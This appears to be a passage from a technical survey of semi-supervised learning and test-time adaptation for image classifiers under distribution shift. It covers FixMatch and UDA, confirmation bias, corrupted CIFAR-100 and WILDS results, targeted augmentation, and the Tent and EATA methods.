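Most of the evidence on this problem concerns a simplified relative of UDA, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues introduced in *FixMatch* (2020). FixMatch handles each unlabeled image in three steps:

1. Flip and shift the image slightly, and let the network predict class probabilities for this weak view.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, make that class the image's pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the image for now.
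3. Apply strong augmentation to the same image, such as RandAugment followed by Cutout, and train the network to predict the pseudo-label for this strong view.

If $q(x)$ is the prediction on the weak view, $\hat y(x)$ its top class, $\hat x$ the strong view and $\beta$ the threshold, the loss on a batch $B$ of unlabeled images is

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[\max_y q_y(x)\ge\beta\big]\,\big(-\log p_\theta(\hat y(x)\mid\hat x)\big)$$

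FixMatch adds this term to the ordinary loss on labeled images. UDA has the same structure but sharpens the prediction instead of replacing it with a single class. In practice the two targets are almost the same. If the network predicts (0.96, 0.03, 0.01), UDA's sharpening raises the leading probability to 0.9998, and FixMatch raises it to 1. The confidence threshold matters more. An image with a leading probability of 0.85 passes UDA's CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.8, but FixMatch ignores it.

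Sohn and colleagues' tests are consistent with this. Once they used a threshold, replacing hard pseudo-labels with sharpened ones made no significant difference, while a low threshold reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 1.5 points. A high threshold leaves fewer pseudo-labels, but a larger share of them are correct.

Sohn and colleagues ran FixMatch and UDA in the same code on CIFAR-10. With 250 labels, FixMatch had 5.07% error and UDA had 8.82%. With 4,000 labels, the errors were 4.26% and 4.88%. Xie and colleagues had reported 5.43% for UDA with 250 labels, so much of the gap at that label count may come from the implementation.

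FixMatch depends on the weak view being easier to classify than the strong one. When Sohn and colleagues took pseudo-labels from strongly augmented images, training diverged early. When they used weak augmentation for both views, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. Even the weak view of a corrupted photograph is hard to classify, because flipping or shifting a noisy image leaves the noise in place.

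### Confirmation bias

A network that trains on its own wrong pseudo-labels becomes more confident in them and harder to correct. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels "confirmation bias".

Suppose a network trained on clean labeled images is given a very noisy photograph of a bird. Like the network that Geirhos and colleagues tested, it predicts "bottle", with a probability of 96%. This exceeds FixMatch's confidence threshold, so FixMatch trains the network to predict "bottle" for strongly augmented copies of the photograph. This training raises the network's confidence in "bottle", including for other noisy photographs that share many of the same features. Some that it had labeled "bottle" with 90% confidence now pass the threshold too, adding more wrong pseudo-labels.

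The labeled examples discourage such errors on clean images, because the loss on labeled birds goes up if the network starts classifying clean birds as bottles. But no labeled image is noisy, so the network can satisfy both losses by classifying clean images correctly and noisy ones as bottles. UDA's theorem fails in this situation, where the corrupted images belong to components that contain no labels. The threshold helps only if the network is unsure when it is wrong.

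Confirmation bias is a problem even when all the images are clean. Arazo and colleagues found that a basic form of pseudo-labeling had 11.40% error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Adding Mixup, which discourages overconfidence, cut this to 7.16%. With 500 labels, error was 32.10% even with Mixup. With so few labels, a random batch of 100 images contains only about one labeled image, so the pseudo-labels dominate training. They therefore set a minimum number of labeled images per batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that the bias is worse with fewer labels, and that much of it probably sets in early in training, when more of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

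### A corrupted version of CIFAR-100

Liang and colleagues tested what happens when the unlabeled pool is corrupted. They kept the labeled CIFAR-100 images clean, applied ten types of corruption to half or all of the unlabeled pool, and held out the other five types for testing. They then measured accuracy on clean images, on the ten corruptions in the pool and on the five held-out ones. Accuracy on the held-out corruptions is the closest to what CIFAR-100-C is meant to measure, since the network has seen the other ten during training.

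The table gives accuracy for supervised training on the labeled images alone, for FixMatch, and for FixMatch with the repair that Liang and colleagues propose.

| Labels | Pool corrupted | Training | Clean | Pool corruptions | Held-out corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Half | Supervised | 10.6% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| 400 | Half | FixMatch | 25.8% | 4.7% | 16.5% |
| 400 | Half | Repaired FixMatch | 37.0% | 23.2% | 25.8% |
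| 400 | All | Supervised | 10.6% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| 400 | All | FixMatch | 15.7% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| 400 | All | Repaired FixMatch | 25.7% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| 4,000 | All | Supervised | 48.0% | 17.0% | 24.0% |
| 4,000 | All | FixMatch | 53.0% | 16.0% | 39.0% |
| 4,000 | All | Repaired FixMatch | 60.2% | 52.5% | 51.2% |
| 10,000 | All | Supervised | 61.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |
| 10,000 | All | FixMatch | 65.3% | 33.0% | 52.8% |
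| 10,000 | All | Repaired FixMatch | 69.1% | 57.8% | 58.0% |

FixMatch raised clean accuracy in every setting, even when the pool contained no clean images. Its effect on accuracy under the pool corruptions depended on the number of labels. With 400 labels (four per class) and a fully corrupted pool, its accuracy was less than half that of supervised training. With 4,000 labels it made almost no difference, and with 10,000 it added 12.2 points.

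Increasing the number of labels from 4,000 to 10,000 raised the supervised network's accuracy on these corruptions only from 17.0% to 20.8%, but raised FixMatch's from 16.0% to 33.0%. A slightly better starting point therefore seems to help FixMatch a great deal, as we would expect if correct pseudo-labels spread in the same way as wrong ones.

### Why FixMatch did better on corruptions it hadn't seen

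On the held-out corruptions, FixMatch with 4,000 labels scored 15 points higher than supervised training, but on the ten kinds of corruption in its unlabeled training set, it scored a point lower. It seems odd that training on those ten kinds helped with others but not with the ten themselves.

Some methods did worse on the ten pool corruptions than supervised training did. Difficulty can't explain this, although the pool corruptions may be harder than the held-out ones, since the supervised network also did worse on them. The most extreme case is FreeMatch, a successor to FixMatch that adjusts its threshold during training. With 400 labels and a half-corrupted pool, it scored 35.0% on clean images and 21.0% on held-out corruptions, but only 1.4% on the pool corruptions, where supervised training scored 8.9% and random guessing would score 1%.

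Confirmation bias is the most likely explanation. The network gave pseudo-labels only to images with the pool corruptions, so it could learn to associate those corruptions, but not the held-out ones, with particular wrong classes. Liang and colleagues' plots of the network's internal features are consistent with this. FixMatch placed the clean labeled images and the corrupted unlabeled images in separate clusters, while the repaired version mixed them together.

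Some of the gain on held-out corruptions may come from strong augmentation, which FixMatch applies to every unlabeled image and which ordinary supervised training often lacks. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests another reason, based on a theoretical analysis of a three-layer network. It models each class as having two features that are each enough to identify it, such as a car's wheels and its lights. In this setting, supervised training learns only some of these features and can be wrong on up to half of the images that show just one. FixMatch learns both, because strong augmentation sometimes hides one feature and forces the network to use the other.

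A network that can use several features should be more robust to a corruption that destroys one of them. But the theory assumes that the labeled and unlabeled images come from the same distribution, so it can't predict the effect of corrupted unlabeled images. Training on the labeled images alone with FixMatch's augmentation would show how much of the gain depends on pseudo-labels.

### Adapting before pseudo-labeling

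Liang and colleagues try to improve the pseudo-labels before the network trains on them. They add a second task, in which the network predicts how far an image has been rotated. The correct rotation is known for any image, corrupted or not, so this task needs no human labels. The two tasks share the network's early layers, with weights $\theta_g$, and have separate layers after that.

The network learns both tasks throughout training. For each unlabeled batch, it also does the following:

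1. Take one gradient step on the rotation task, using the unlabeled images. This produces temporary weights $\theta_g'=\theta_g-\eta\nabla\ell_s$, where $\ell_s$ is the rotation loss and $\eta$ is the step size.
2. Use the temporary weights to predict pseudo-labels for the batch, and keep those above the threshold.
3. Discard the temporary weights, return to $\theta_g$, and train on the pseudo-labels as FixMatch does.

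The idea comes from test-time training, which takes similar steps on test images. It works if improving at rotation also improves classification. For a small step, the classification loss $\ell_m$ changes as follows:

$$\ell_m(\theta_g')\approx\ell_m(\theta_g)-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell_m,\nabla\ell_s\rangle$$

If the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions, their inner product is positive and the step lowers the classification loss, even though nobody knows the true labels. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, larger inner products went with larger improvements.

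With 4,000 labels, the repair raised FixMatch's accuracy by 36.5 points on the pool corruptions, 12.2 on the held-out ones and 7.2 on clean images. The most direct evidence that it improves pseudo-labels comes from Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles, including artworks, clip art and photographs. Across six combinations of styles, 19 to 36% of the pseudo-labels that plain FixMatch used were correct, compared with 66 to 80% after the repair. Training on rotation without the temporary step helped much less and sometimes did harm, so the benefit isn't just from having a second task.

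Liang and colleagues limit the repair to one step because adapting further could pull the network away from its main task. Sharing too many layers had that effect. In one Office-Home test, clean accuracy fell from 45.4% to 1.3% when the two tasks shared all four blocks of the network instead of three.

The repair also matters less for some methods. ReMixMatch, a predecessor of FixMatch, already includes a rotation task and pushes its predictions toward the class balance of the labeled set, which should make the network less likely to classify every noisy image as a bottle. With 4,000 labels and a fully corrupted pool, Liang and colleagues report that ReMixMatch without the repair scored 68.4% on clean images, 35.8% on pool corruptions and 58.1% on held-out corruptions. The repair added only 2 or 3 points to each. Unrepaired ReMixMatch still beat repaired FixMatch on clean images and held-out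 corruptions, but was far behind on pool corruptions. For held-out corruptions, the choice of method therefore mattered more in this experiment than the repair.

### Domain adaptation as an alternative

Liang and colleagues also tested two well-known domain adaptation methods, DANN and CDAN. Each trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict from the classifier's internal features whether an image came from the labeled or the unlabeled set. The classifier learns to produce features that make this prediction harder, which should make its features for clean and corrupted images similar.

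| Training, fully corrupted pool | Labels | Clean | Pool corruptions | Held-out corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 4,000 | 46.7% | 30.8% | 27.6% |
| CDAN | 4,000 | 47.1% | 31.3% | 28.8% |
| DANN | 10,000 | 61.4% | 42.7% | 37.8% |
| CDAN | 10,000 | 62.6% | 41.1% | 39.1% |

Both methods did better than plain FixMatch on the pool corruptions and worse on the held-out ones. This reverses FixMatch's pattern, which makes sense for methods that align the network with one particular set of images. Clean accuracy stayed within about a point of supervised training, although Liang and colleagues write that domain adaptation sacrifices performance on clean images. With 400 labels, neither method changed any of the three accuracies much.

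Domain adaptation may be able to do better than these results. Liang and colleagues used the same training settings for all methods, and some baselines seem to have failed to train. In one test on Office-31, a collection of images of office objects, CDAN scored 2.9%, about chance, on images like the labeled ones, while supervised training scored 65.9%. AdaMatch, which was designed for both semi-supervised learning and domain adaptation, scored only 19.1% on clean CIFAR-100 images when trained with 4,000 labels.

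Aligning the labeled and unlabeled sets remains a popular approach. Nakayama and Okuda (2026), in *Integrating Distribution Matching into Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, extend a pseudo-labeling method with a loss that matches the features of labeled and unlabeled images. *Accuracy Improvement of Semi-Supervised Segmentation Using Supervised ClassMix and Sup-Unsup Feature Discriminator* (2026) uses a discriminator for segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image. The weakness of alignment is that the two sets can match overall while individual classes don't, for example if foggy images of dogs are matched with clear images of cats.

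A theoretical result by Jia, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments*, helps to show what alignment needs to achieve. Their upper bound on a model's error includes the gap

$$\big|\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{pool}}(f)-\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(f)\,\big|$$

between a model's error rates on the mismatched unlabeled images and on the test images. The gap enters the bound twice, once for the model that predicts the pseudo-labels and once for the final model. Liang and colleagues' supervised network with 4,000 labels had 83.0% error on the pool corruptions and 52.0% on clean images, a gap of 31 points before any pseudo-labeling began. Their repair acts on the pseudo-labels. Bidirectional adaptation, a method that *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* describes, addresses both parts. It adapts to the unlabeled data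 to predict pseudo-labels, and to the target data to make the final predictions.

### UDA on mismatched data

Liang and colleagues didn't test UDA. Two benchmarks with other kinds of mismatch suggest that a corrupted pool would harm UDA less than it would harm FixMatch, even though UDA's lower threshold would let more wrong pseudo-labels through.

Jia and colleagues converted a growing share of the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images to greyscale. Greyscale conversion is a mild change, but like a corruption it removes information and leaves the label correct. UDA's accuracy fell from 50.5% when the unlabeled images matched the labeled ones to 43.8% at the worst level of mismatch, and FixMatch's fell from 55.1% to 43.0%. Both ended up below the 47.3% reached by supervised training, which ignores the unlabeled images. UDA lost less accuracy, mainly because it started lower, and FixMatch had the higher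 average over all levels.

UDA's advantage was clearer when the unlabeled pool contained classes missing from the labeled set. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* added images from such classes while keeping the number of images from known classes fixed, so that any loss of accuracy came from the additions. On CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, UDA's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 55.2% and FixMatch's from 61.2% to 36.5%. Supervised training scored 61.7%.

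The two benchmarks give different explanations for FixMatch's weakness. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* attributes it to FixMatch's fixed threshold, but UDA's threshold is also fixed. Jia and colleagues point out that UDA also uses training signal annealing to limit which labeled examples it trains on, and suggest that this keeps the selected labeled and unlabeled examples more alike. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by removing annealing from UDA or adding it to FixMatch.

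Mismatched images don't always reduce accuracy. Adding handwritten digits to the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images raised FixMatch's accuracy from 61.2% to about 70%, though digits are unrelated to the classes it was learning. *IOMatch* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering out unfamiliar images can reduce accuracy further when labels are very scarce, because the filter is unreliable. Real collections may combine several problems, and *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) studies unlabeled pools that differ from the labeled set in both their classes and how common each class is.

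*Fix-A-Step* (Huang, Sidhom and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the unlabeled images but checks each update. It uses the gradient of the unlabeled loss, $g^U$, only when $\langle g^L,g^U\rangle>0$, where $g^L$ is the gradient of the labeled loss. This condition means that a step based on the unlabeled batch also helps on the labeled images. On a CIFAR-10 task with six animal classes and an unlabeled pool in which half the classes didn't match, the method reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for a competing method that filters images.

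Fix-A-Step did less well in the later benchmark with unseen classes, where its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.2% to 50.9%. That was better than FixMatch but well below supervised training. A corrupted unlabeled pool could be even harder for this method, because its check uses only the labeled images. If those are all clean, an update that teaches the model to label noisy birds as bottles may not conflict with them, and it would then pass the check.

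## Unlabeled data from hospitals, satellites and other real settings

Liang and colleagues corrupted their unlabeled images with software, so they knew exactly what had changed and that the corruption had not changed the correct labels. Images from a new hospital differ from the training images in ways that nobody chose, usually several at once.

Robustness to software corruptions only weakly predicts robustness on newly collected photographs. Taori and colleagues compared the two across 204 ImageNet models. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the new set of ordinary photographs. Noisy Student made a large gain on ImageNet-C but only narrowed the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

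However, Taori and colleagues found that brightness and Gaussian blur predicted accuracy on new datasets better than most corruptions did, and *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions are much more predictive than others. ImageNetV2 also contains few badly degraded pictures, so a weak correlation there doesn't mean that training against artificial fog is useless in real fog.

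### The WILDS experiments

WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of them. Some come from the same places as the labeled training data, some from the places used for tuning or testing, and some from extra places with no labels at all. The table lists which of these sources the main experiments used. None of the unlabeled examples appear in the test sets.

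| Dataset | Task | What differs at test time | Unlabeled examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue in patches of lymph node slides | Hospital | 600,000 from the test hospital |
| FMoW | Identify buildings and land use in satellite images | Year, with scores by region | 173,000 from the test years |
| iWildCam | Identify animals in photos from fixed cameras | Camera | 819,000 from 3,215 other cameras |
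| PovertyMap | Estimate an area's wealth from satellite images | Country | 55,000 from the test countries |
| GlobalWheat | Locate wheat heads in photos of fields | Place and time | 9,000 from the test sessions |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict the biological activity of molecules | Core structure of the molecule | 517,000 with the test structures |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Group the comment mentions | 1.6 million extra comments |
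| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | Reviewer | 269,000 by the test reviewers |

The team compared supervised training with seven methods that use unlabeled data. Three rely on pseudo-labels: FixMatch, Noisy Student and the older Pseudo-Label, which lacks FixMatch's separate weak view. DANN and CORAL are domain adaptation methods that make the features of labeled and unlabeled examples similar. SwAV pretrains an image network to assign altered copies of an image to the same cluster, and masked language modeling pretrains a text network to fill in missing words. The team did not test UDA, and FixMatch is the closest to it of the methods they did test.

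For almost every method and dataset, the team tried ten random settings and kept the one that scored best on labeled data from a separate place. For Camelyon17, it trained on three hospitals, tuned on a fourth and tested on a fifth. This is more realistic than tuning on the test hospital, because a real user would have no labels from there. For SwAV and masked language modeling, the team pretrained with default settings and tuned only the supervised training that followed. It gave methods that used unlabeled data about twice as much computation as supervised training. On the three image classification tasks and PovertyMap, the supervised networks also trained with strong augmentation, so a method had to add something beyond augmented labeled images to beat them.

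### Accuracy on familiar and new data

Most methods did no better than supervised training. The clear exceptions were Noisy Student and SwAV on Camelyon17 and FMoW. In the table, "familiar" means new images from the hospitals, years or cameras used in training. Scores are average accuracy for Camelyon17, accuracy in the worst region for FMoW, and macro F1 for iWildCam. Macro F1 accounts for both missed animals and false identifications, and weights every species equally.

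| Training | Camelyon17, familiar | Camelyon17, new | FMoW, familiar | FMoW, new | iWildCam, familiar | iWildCam, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no strong augmentation | 85.8 | 70.8 | 59.3 | 33.7 | 46.7 | 30.6 |
| Supervised | 90.6 | 82.0 | 60.6 | 34.8 | 47.0 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 90.4 | 77.9 | 58.9 | 34.1 | 40.5 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 86.9 | 68.4 | 57.9 | 34.6 | 48.5 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 33.7 | 47.3 | 30.3 |
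| FixMatch | 91.3 | 71.0 | 58.6 | 32.1 | 46.3 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 93.2 | 86.7 | 61.3 | 37.8 | 47.5 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 92.3 | 91.4 | 61.8 | 36.3 | 47.3 | 29.0 |

Noisy Student gained 4.7 points at the new hospital and 3.0 on new satellite images, and it also did slightly better on familiar data. The hospital gain is somewhat uncertain because supervised accuracy there, which averaged 82.0%, had a standard deviation of 7.4 points between training runs. With at most ten networks trained for each entry, the standard error of that average is at least 2.3 points. Noisy Student's accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which is useful to a hospital that will deploy only one network.

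SwAV's gain may be larger on Camelyon17 because that network started from random weights, while the networks for FMoW and iWildCam had already trained on ImageNet. Some of the 9.4 points may therefore come from pretraining of any kind, rather than from anything specific to the new hospital.

With FixMatch, accuracy on Camelyon17 rose from 90.6% to 91.3% at the training hospitals but fell by 11 points at the new hospital. A developer who checked only the training hospitals would have missed the drop.

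On the other five datasets, no method clearly beat supervised training, and several did much worse. The PovertyMap score is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower. In new countries, supervised training scored 0.49, Noisy Student 0.42 and FixMatch 0.30. In countries seen in training, the scores were 0.66, 0.61 and 0.54, in the same order.

### How much true labels would help

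For four datasets, the "unlabeled" examples had labels that the team hid. Training on them with the true labels gives a rough upper limit for what pseudo-labels could achieve.

| Dataset | Supervised | Best method with unlabeled data | True labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 34.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.9 | 56.4 |

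On FMoW, true labels added 23.9 points, and Noisy Student achieved about an eighth of that gain. On iWildCam, true labels added 11.8 points, and no method achieved any of the gain. True labels also helped on familiar data, raising FMoW from 60.6 to 65.4 and iWildCam from 47.0 to 54.6. On the two text datasets, even perfect pseudo-labels would have added only two or three points.

Better consistency training probably couldn't close the whole gap on images. If a kind of building looks quite different in a new region, a label gives the network information that the picture alone may not. The iWildCam comparison also slightly favors true labels. About 13% of the extra images showed classes missing from the labeled data, and the team removed these images before training with true labels. It also doubled the computation for that training. The methods without labels apparently had to train on images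 of the extra classes, and unseen classes badly hurt FixMatch in the CIFAR experiments.

### Why augmentation worked for some datasets

Photographs can be altered in many ways that keep the label correct. The team's version of RandAugment includes random colour changes, which on Camelyon17 resemble the differences between hospitals' stains. Strong augmentation alone raised supervised accuracy at the new hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%.

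Other kinds of data can be altered in fewer ways without changing the labels. Shifting a photo of a wheat field means also shifting the boxes that mark the wheat heads, and changing one atom in a molecule can change its biological activity. Sagawa and colleagues therefore ran Noisy Student without augmentation on the wheat and molecule data, which removed most of what makes it a consistency method. They also left out text augmentation because it is less standard, so the poor text results don't test UDA's back-translation.

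PovertyMap had augmentations, but they didn't help supervised training either. Its satellite images include bands outside visible light, for which researchers have developed few augmentations. The task is also to predict a number, so the network has no class probabilities for filtering out doubtful pseudo-labels.

### Why a fixed teacher may be safer

Noisy Student scored almost 16 points higher than FixMatch on images from Camelyon17's new hospital. Sagawa and colleagues suspect this is because FixMatch updates its pseudo-labels from the start of training, while Noisy Student keeps them fixed for a whole round. Errors from Noisy Student's teacher can still carry over to the student, but they can't multiply within that round.

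This fits the earlier evidence on confirmation bias, but a fixed teacher isn't always better. The team also trained the methods on photographs and tested them on sketches from DomainNet, a standard dataset. FixMatch reached 50.2% on the sketches, compared with 39.7% for Noisy Student and 35.9% for supervised training. For this test, the team followed common practice and tuned the methods with true labels for sketches, which makes it easier to reject settings where pseudo-labeling goes wrong. FixMatch may therefore improve more than Noisy Student when its initial pseudo-labels are good enough, but do more harm when nobody can check them.

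*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023) shows theoretically that training on pseudo-labels can find the best linear classifier for the new data if it starts with a good classifier built on features from pretraining like SwAV's.

Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, use pseudo-labels even more cautiously. They train several candidate models on half of the labeled data and a separate model on the other half. They use the separate model's predictions on the new data only to choose among the candidates, so no model trains on its own mistakes. This addresses the tuning problem directly, but their guarantees cover kernel methods, not deep networks. The guarantees also require that every new input could have occurred in the original setting, which would not hold for an entirely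 unfamiliar stain.

### New stains and new patients

If a laboratory stained and scanned neighbouring slices of the same tissue in two ways, the diagnosis would be the same. A new stain or scanner is like a corruption in that it changes the image but not the label, so a network can safely learn to ignore the change.

A change of population differs from corruption because no original image has been altered. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, point out that Camelyon17 contains both kinds of change. Stain colour differs between hospitals and carries no lasting information about tumours. Cancer stage, which affects how tumours look, also differs. Nearly half the patients at one training hospital were at a later stage than most patients at the other two. Ignoring everything that varies between hospitals would therefore discard useful evidence.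 The same is true of wildlife camera photos, where the exact arrangement of trees is irrelevant but the habitat helps to identify the animal, since a wild African elephant is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest.

Medical and satellite datasets vary in how much of their variation resembles image corruption. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) uses Camelyon17 to study stain and scanner differences, and two chest X-ray collections to study differences in disease prevalence and viewing position. *OT on the Map* (2026) attributes differences between places in FMoW to geography, culture and socioeconomic conditions, which do not resemble blur or noise.

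Population changes can also make confident pseudo-labels wrong. Half of the labeled Camelyon17 patches contain tumour, but Sagawa and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the unlabeled ones do. Suppose a network trained on the labeled patches gives a patch a 95% probability of tumour, and that this would be accurate on balanced data. If tumours look the same in both sets, the odds for an unlabeled patch are

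$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}=1$$

FixMatch's pseudo-labels of "tumour" would be wrong half the time if they only just passed 0.95, the highest confidence threshold tried. Making predictions consistent across copies of a patch can't correct this, because the error comes from how common tumours are. Noisy Student used the same unlabeled patches and still improved, so the imbalance between tumour and normal patches can't be the whole reason FixMatch failed.

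### Results since 2021

Gao and colleagues tailored their augmentations to each shift. For slides, they varied colour only along the axes of the two standard stains. For camera photos, they cut out the animal and pasted it onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded that species, which varies the scenery but roughly preserves the habitat. *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) combined these augmentations with SwAV pretraining. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-designed augmentations with a general one, Frequency-Pixel Connect. It uses a Fourier transform to give a labeled image some of the colour and contrast of an unlabeled image from the new setting, while keeping most of the labeled image's shapes. It then blends in some of the unlabeled image's pixels.

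| Training | Camelyon17, familiar | Camelyon17, new | iWildCam, familiar | iWildCam, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no augmentation | 89.3 | 65.2 | 46.4 | 30.4 |
| SwAV pretraining | 92.3 | 91.4 | 46.4 | 31.2 |
| Targeted augmentation | 96.7 | 90.5 | 51.4 | 36.1 |
| Connect Later | 98.5 | 94.9 | 51.7 | 36.9 |
| Frequency-Pixel Connect | 98.7 | 96.3 | 51.3 | 36.3 |

Targeted augmentation, which uses no unlabeled images, beat Noisy Student's 2021 scores on both datasets and also improved accuracy on familiar data. On Camelyon17, the accuracy gap between familiar and new hospitals has shrunk from 24 points to about 2. Blending pixels without the Fourier step cut accuracy at the new hospital to 69.8%, so the benefit depends on changing the right property of the image.

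Qu and Xie suggest why pretraining helped with slides but not with camera photos. Pretraining should carry over to a new place if augmented images that differ in only class or only place are easier to confuse than images that differ in both. They estimated how easily images are confused by measuring the error of classifiers trained to tell such groups apart. For slides, the error was 16.0% when only the hospital differed, 19.8% when only the class differed and 15.2% when both did, so the condition holds. For camera photos, the corresponding errors were 11.6%, 7.1% and 7.6%, so the condition narrowly fails because the error was lower when only the class differed than when both did. The margins are small, and the camera network had pretrained on ImageNet rather than on camera photos, but Sagawa and colleagues found that pretraining on camera photos didn't help either.

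*HypCBC* (2026) reports 94.0% accuracy at Camelyon17's test hospital with ordinary supervised training. This is 12 points above the 2021 figure, probably because the pretrained network is stronger. RandAugment reaches 93.9% and AugMix 92.7%, so neither improves on ordinary training, although AugMix does help on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

Satellite results have improved mainly through larger networks and information about location. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) reports models that use an image's location and beat the previous best scores on the WILDS leaderboards (51.8% in FMoW's worst region and a correlation of 0.53 on PovertyMap). These models also tended to beat standard domain adaptation. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026), which adjusts a pretrained CLIP model using a few images from each new place, reaches 46.5% in FMoW's worst region. These FMoW scores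 are well above Noisy Student's 37.8%, but below the 58.7% that a much smaller network reached with true labels in 2021.

The 2021 conclusion therefore holds for generic methods on most of these datasets, although Camelyon17 is now close to solved. Unlabeled images can still help strong pretrained models. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* found a benefit when the pseudo-labels combined the predictions of several such models, though not in tests on WILDS. On iWildCam, pretraining has had the larger effect. Qu and Xie's fine-tuned CLIP model scored 42.8 on new cameras, and targeted augmentation raised that to 44.2, about the same score the smaller network had reached with true labels for the extra photos.

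## Adaptation at test time on corrupted images

All the methods described so far finish training before the classifier is used. To handle a new scanner, a hospital would have to collect unlabeled slides and train again. Test-time adaptation avoids this by learning from the unlabeled images the classifier receives during use, and most versions don't need the original training data. The main methods differ in how much of the network they change, from a few stored averages to most of its layers.

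### Batch-norm adaptation

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers. For each channel, which is the output of one learned pattern detector, the layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$x'=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Normally, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are averages stored during training, which can be badly wrong for corrupted images. Batch-norm adaptation replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the current test batch. It computes no gradients and does not change the learned weights.

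Suppose a channel outputs 2, 2, 6 and 6 for four clean images, and its stored mean and standard deviation are 4 and 2. Normalization turns these outputs into −1, −1, 1 and 1. If fog changes the outputs to 4, 4, 6 and 6, normalizing with the stored statistics gives 0, 0, 1 and 1, which halves the difference between the first two images and the last two. The foggy batch has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalizing with recomputed statistics gives −1, −1, 1 and 1 again.

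The recovery is exact here because the fog changed every output by the same rule, halving it and adding 3. Real corruptions also destroy detail, which rescaling can't bring back.

### Lowering entropy with Tent

Tent starts with the same recomputed statistics but also adjusts the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. It changes them to lower the average entropy of its predictions on a batch of $B$ images:

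$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c}p_\theta(c\mid x_i)\log p_\theta(c\mid x_i)$$

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.90 and (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) has 0.61, so the second has the lower Tent loss. For a single prediction with entropy $H$, a gradient step on this loss raises the score of any class whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$. This cutoff is about 0.41 for the first prediction, so only the score of its most likely class rises.

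Wang and colleagues chose entropy because it is related to error but needs no labels. On CIFAR-100-C, confident predictions were right more often, and heavier corruption raised both the entropy and the classification loss. But because entropy doesn't depend on the true label, Tent can reinforce wrong predictions, as UDA's sharpening can. In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of photographed house numbers before adaptation and 79.8% after Tent.

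A network could also reach low entropy by giving every image the same confident label. Tent makes this less likely by updating only a few parameters, the scales and shifts, which all the images in a batch share. By default, it makes predictions for a batch before updating these parameters, so each update affects only later batches.

### How EATA filters images

EATA, a 2022 extension of Tent, predicts a label for every image but learns from only some of them. It leaves an image out of the update in two cases:

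- The entropy of the prediction is above a threshold, such as $0.4\ln C$ for $C$ classes. With ten classes the threshold is 0.92, roughly the entropy of a prediction that gives one class 80% and splits the rest evenly.
- The prediction is too similar to a running average of the predictions EATA has already learned from, so the image would probably add little. EATA measures this by cosine similarity.

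The entropy threshold does much the same job as UDA's confidence mask.

EATA also guards against forgetting what the network learned in training. It adds a penalty for moving the scales and shifts, $\theta_i$, away from their original values, $\theta_i^0$:

$$\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2$$

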